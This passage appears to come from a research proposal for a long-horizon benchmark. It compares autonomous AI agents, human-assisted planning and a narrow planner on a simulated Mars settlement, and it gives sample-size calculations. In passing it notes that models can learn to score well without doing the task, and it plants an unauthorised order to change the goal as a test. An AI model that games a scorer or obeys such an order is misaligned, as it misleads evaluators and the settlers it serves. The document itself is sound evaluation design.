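For *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers and checked whether about fifteen well-known agent benchmarks reported how long their tasks take humans. Only GAIA, a test for general assistants, clearly reported these times for each difficulty level. The papers that introduced SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, three of the most widely used benchmarks, gave none. Without these times, nobody can compare a benchmark's tasks with METR's or tell how much human work an agent has saved.

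Most benchmarks also score each task separately, so they cannot show whether an agent uses what it learned on one task in the next. Fewer than a dozen papers in the survey tested this. Scoring flaws can also distort a reported result by up to 100% in relative terms. One benchmark, for example, counted empty responses as successes. Designers of a new test should record how long people take, carry consequences forward from year to year, and have someone try to cheat the scoring before testing any model.

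### The same settlement, run four ways

The test proposed here is a simulated Mars settlement of 100 people. Each run lasts between 50 and 70 simulated years, and the managers do not know when it will end. They make decisions every three months. A run succeeds if:

- the settlement never runs out of air, water or food
- it grows at least 95% of its own food in the last five years
- it ends with enough stocks, working equipment and trained people to continue

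Each world has different soil, water and equipment faults, which the managers have to discover. The test must include several decisions that require planning many years ahead, such as choosing a site, starting soil trials that take 15 years, and ordering a power station that takes 12 years to build.

The designers should check that looking further ahead improves the chance of success. They can give two planning programs the simulator's full rules and let one look 5 years ahead and the other 50. If both succeed about equally often, the task does not require long-term planning and needs a new design.

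Four arrangements, or arms, then manage the same worlds with the same budget of $2,000 a run, with a person's time assumed to cost $60 an hour.

| Arm | Who decides | How it spends the money |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant with human planners | People make every decision; the model answers their requests | 30 hours of people's time and $200 of computing |
| Narrow planner alone | A scheduling program that engineers finish before seeing any test world | Mostly engineering, shared across all runs |
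| General agent alone | The agent, with nobody to approve or correct its decisions | Almost all computing |
| General agent with periodic review | The agent, but people review its work every five years and can overrule it | 20 hours of reviews and $800 of computing |

The assistant and both agents should use the same model, and the two agents should use the same harness. Otherwise a better model or better memory could look like an advantage of autonomy.

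Every arm faces the same disruptions on the same dates in a given world:

- A supply ship is lost, and the next one arrives 26 months later.
- Dust permanently cuts the harvest by a third, without any announcement.
- In about the 20th and 40th years, a different company's model replaces the current one and new people replace the planners and reviewers. They receive only the project's files. The narrow planner has to restart from its saved files on a new computer.
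- Someone without authority orders a change of goal. Later, the settlers vote for a real one. Both messages arrive in a form that the narrow planner can read.
- A communications blackout cancels one of the scheduled reviews.

For the human baseline, teams of people who have run utilities or remote stations manage 40 worlds without AI, on the same budget. They practise first, confer, and revise their plans. Each person should manage only a few worlds, because people learn from one world to the next while the agents start afresh. The designers can adjust the difficulty on separate practice worlds until the teams succeed about half the time. With forty runs, they can estimate the teams' success rate to within about 15 percentage points.

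The main measure is the share of runs that succeed. The researchers should also record cost, hours of human work, violations of safety rules, how long each arm takes to detect the smaller harvests, and how it responds to the two orders to change the goal. The agents should not be able to see the scoring program, since models can learn to score well without doing the task well.

Each year, every arm also gives probabilities for events one, five and twenty years ahead. The run is long enough to check the twenty-year forecasts, so the researchers can measure directly whether good short-range forecasters also do well at long range, at least in this simulator. They should compare every forecast with a rule that predicts no change, because the individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat that rule.

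A run stops when the settlement dies out or reaches its hidden end date. If an arm uses up its budget early, the settlement carries on without new decisions. After a software crash, someone who does not know which arm was running decides whether the simulator was at fault and the run should be repeated.

The researchers may check the overall results once, halfway through, and stop early only if a difference has a p-value below 0.005. If they checked after every ten runs and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false positive would rise from 5% to more than 20%.

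### How many runs it takes

Suppose one arm succeeds in 50% of worlds and another in 65%. The number of runs that each arm needs is:

n = (1.96√(2p̄(1−p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average, 0.575. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The result is (1.37 + 0.58)² / 0.15², or about 170 runs per arm.

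Ten runs per arm would give only about a 10% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 690 runs per arm. Small samples are also why Andrews and colleagues did not rank the four model families that played their 23 games.

The figure of 170 is for one comparison, which should be between the general agent alone and the assistant with human planners. Comparing the agent alone with each of the other three arms, without raising the overall risk of a false alarm, would take about 230 runs per arm. Each arm should manage every world once, rather than a few worlds many times.

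With 170 runs in each of its four arms, the test needs 680 runs and costs $1.36 million. Computing need not be the main expense. Andrews and colleagues paid $31 to $229 for each game of Civilization, which took two to eight hours, so 170 games would cost about $5,000 to $39,000.

Failing to find a difference between two arms does not show that they are equal, because with 170 runs each, the measured gap is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. To count two arms as equal for practical purposes, the researchers should require the 95% confidence interval to rule out a 15-point lead for the agent. If the arms are equally good, 170 runs per arm give about an 80% chance of meeting that requirement.

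### Agree on the verdict first

Tetlock and colleagues argue that supporters and critics of long-range forecasting can explain away almost any result, so they want each side to state in advance how much particular results would change its mind. People who disagree about autonomous general AI should do the same before the first run of the test.

The researchers also need to plan a second round, since the human planners might lose the first simply because they are rushed. Thirty hours of human time over 60 simulated years is only seven and a half minutes for each quarterly decision. In the second round, the human planners get five times as many hours. The researchers run it both with the simulator's clock paused while people think and with the clock running.

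| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The agent alone clearly beats the assistant with planners and the narrow planner, and still does when people have five times the hours and the clock waits for them | Supports the claim |
| The assistant with planners or the narrow planner succeeds in at least half the worlds, and the results rule out a 15-point lead for the agent alone | Refutes the claim for this kind of project |
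| The agent alone wins on equal budgets, but people catch up when they have more hours | Autonomy saves money |
| The agent alone wins only when the clock keeps running while people think | Autonomy saves time |
| The reviewed agent does as well as the agent alone, and both beat the other arms in both rounds | The project needs a general agent, but can keep human review |
| No arm succeeds in more than a fifth of worlds | The test was too hard to settle the question |

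If the result supports the claim, the researchers would still need to check whether the agent might just be better at running settlements, including the parts that need no foresight. They could give the same arms a five-year version of the task. If the agent's lead is just as large there, long-term planning does not explain it. Detecting a 15-point difference between the two leads would take about 340 runs per arm for each version of the task.

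Real projects should follow, because every arm might do well only in the simulator. Five nine-month projects per arm would cost about $1 million. Five per arm is too few to rank the arms reliably, because even five successes against one would barely be statistically significant. But the projects could reveal kinds of failure that the simulator never produced, such as a supplier who stops answering or a volunteer who quits. The designers could then add those failures to the simulated settlement and run the comparison again.
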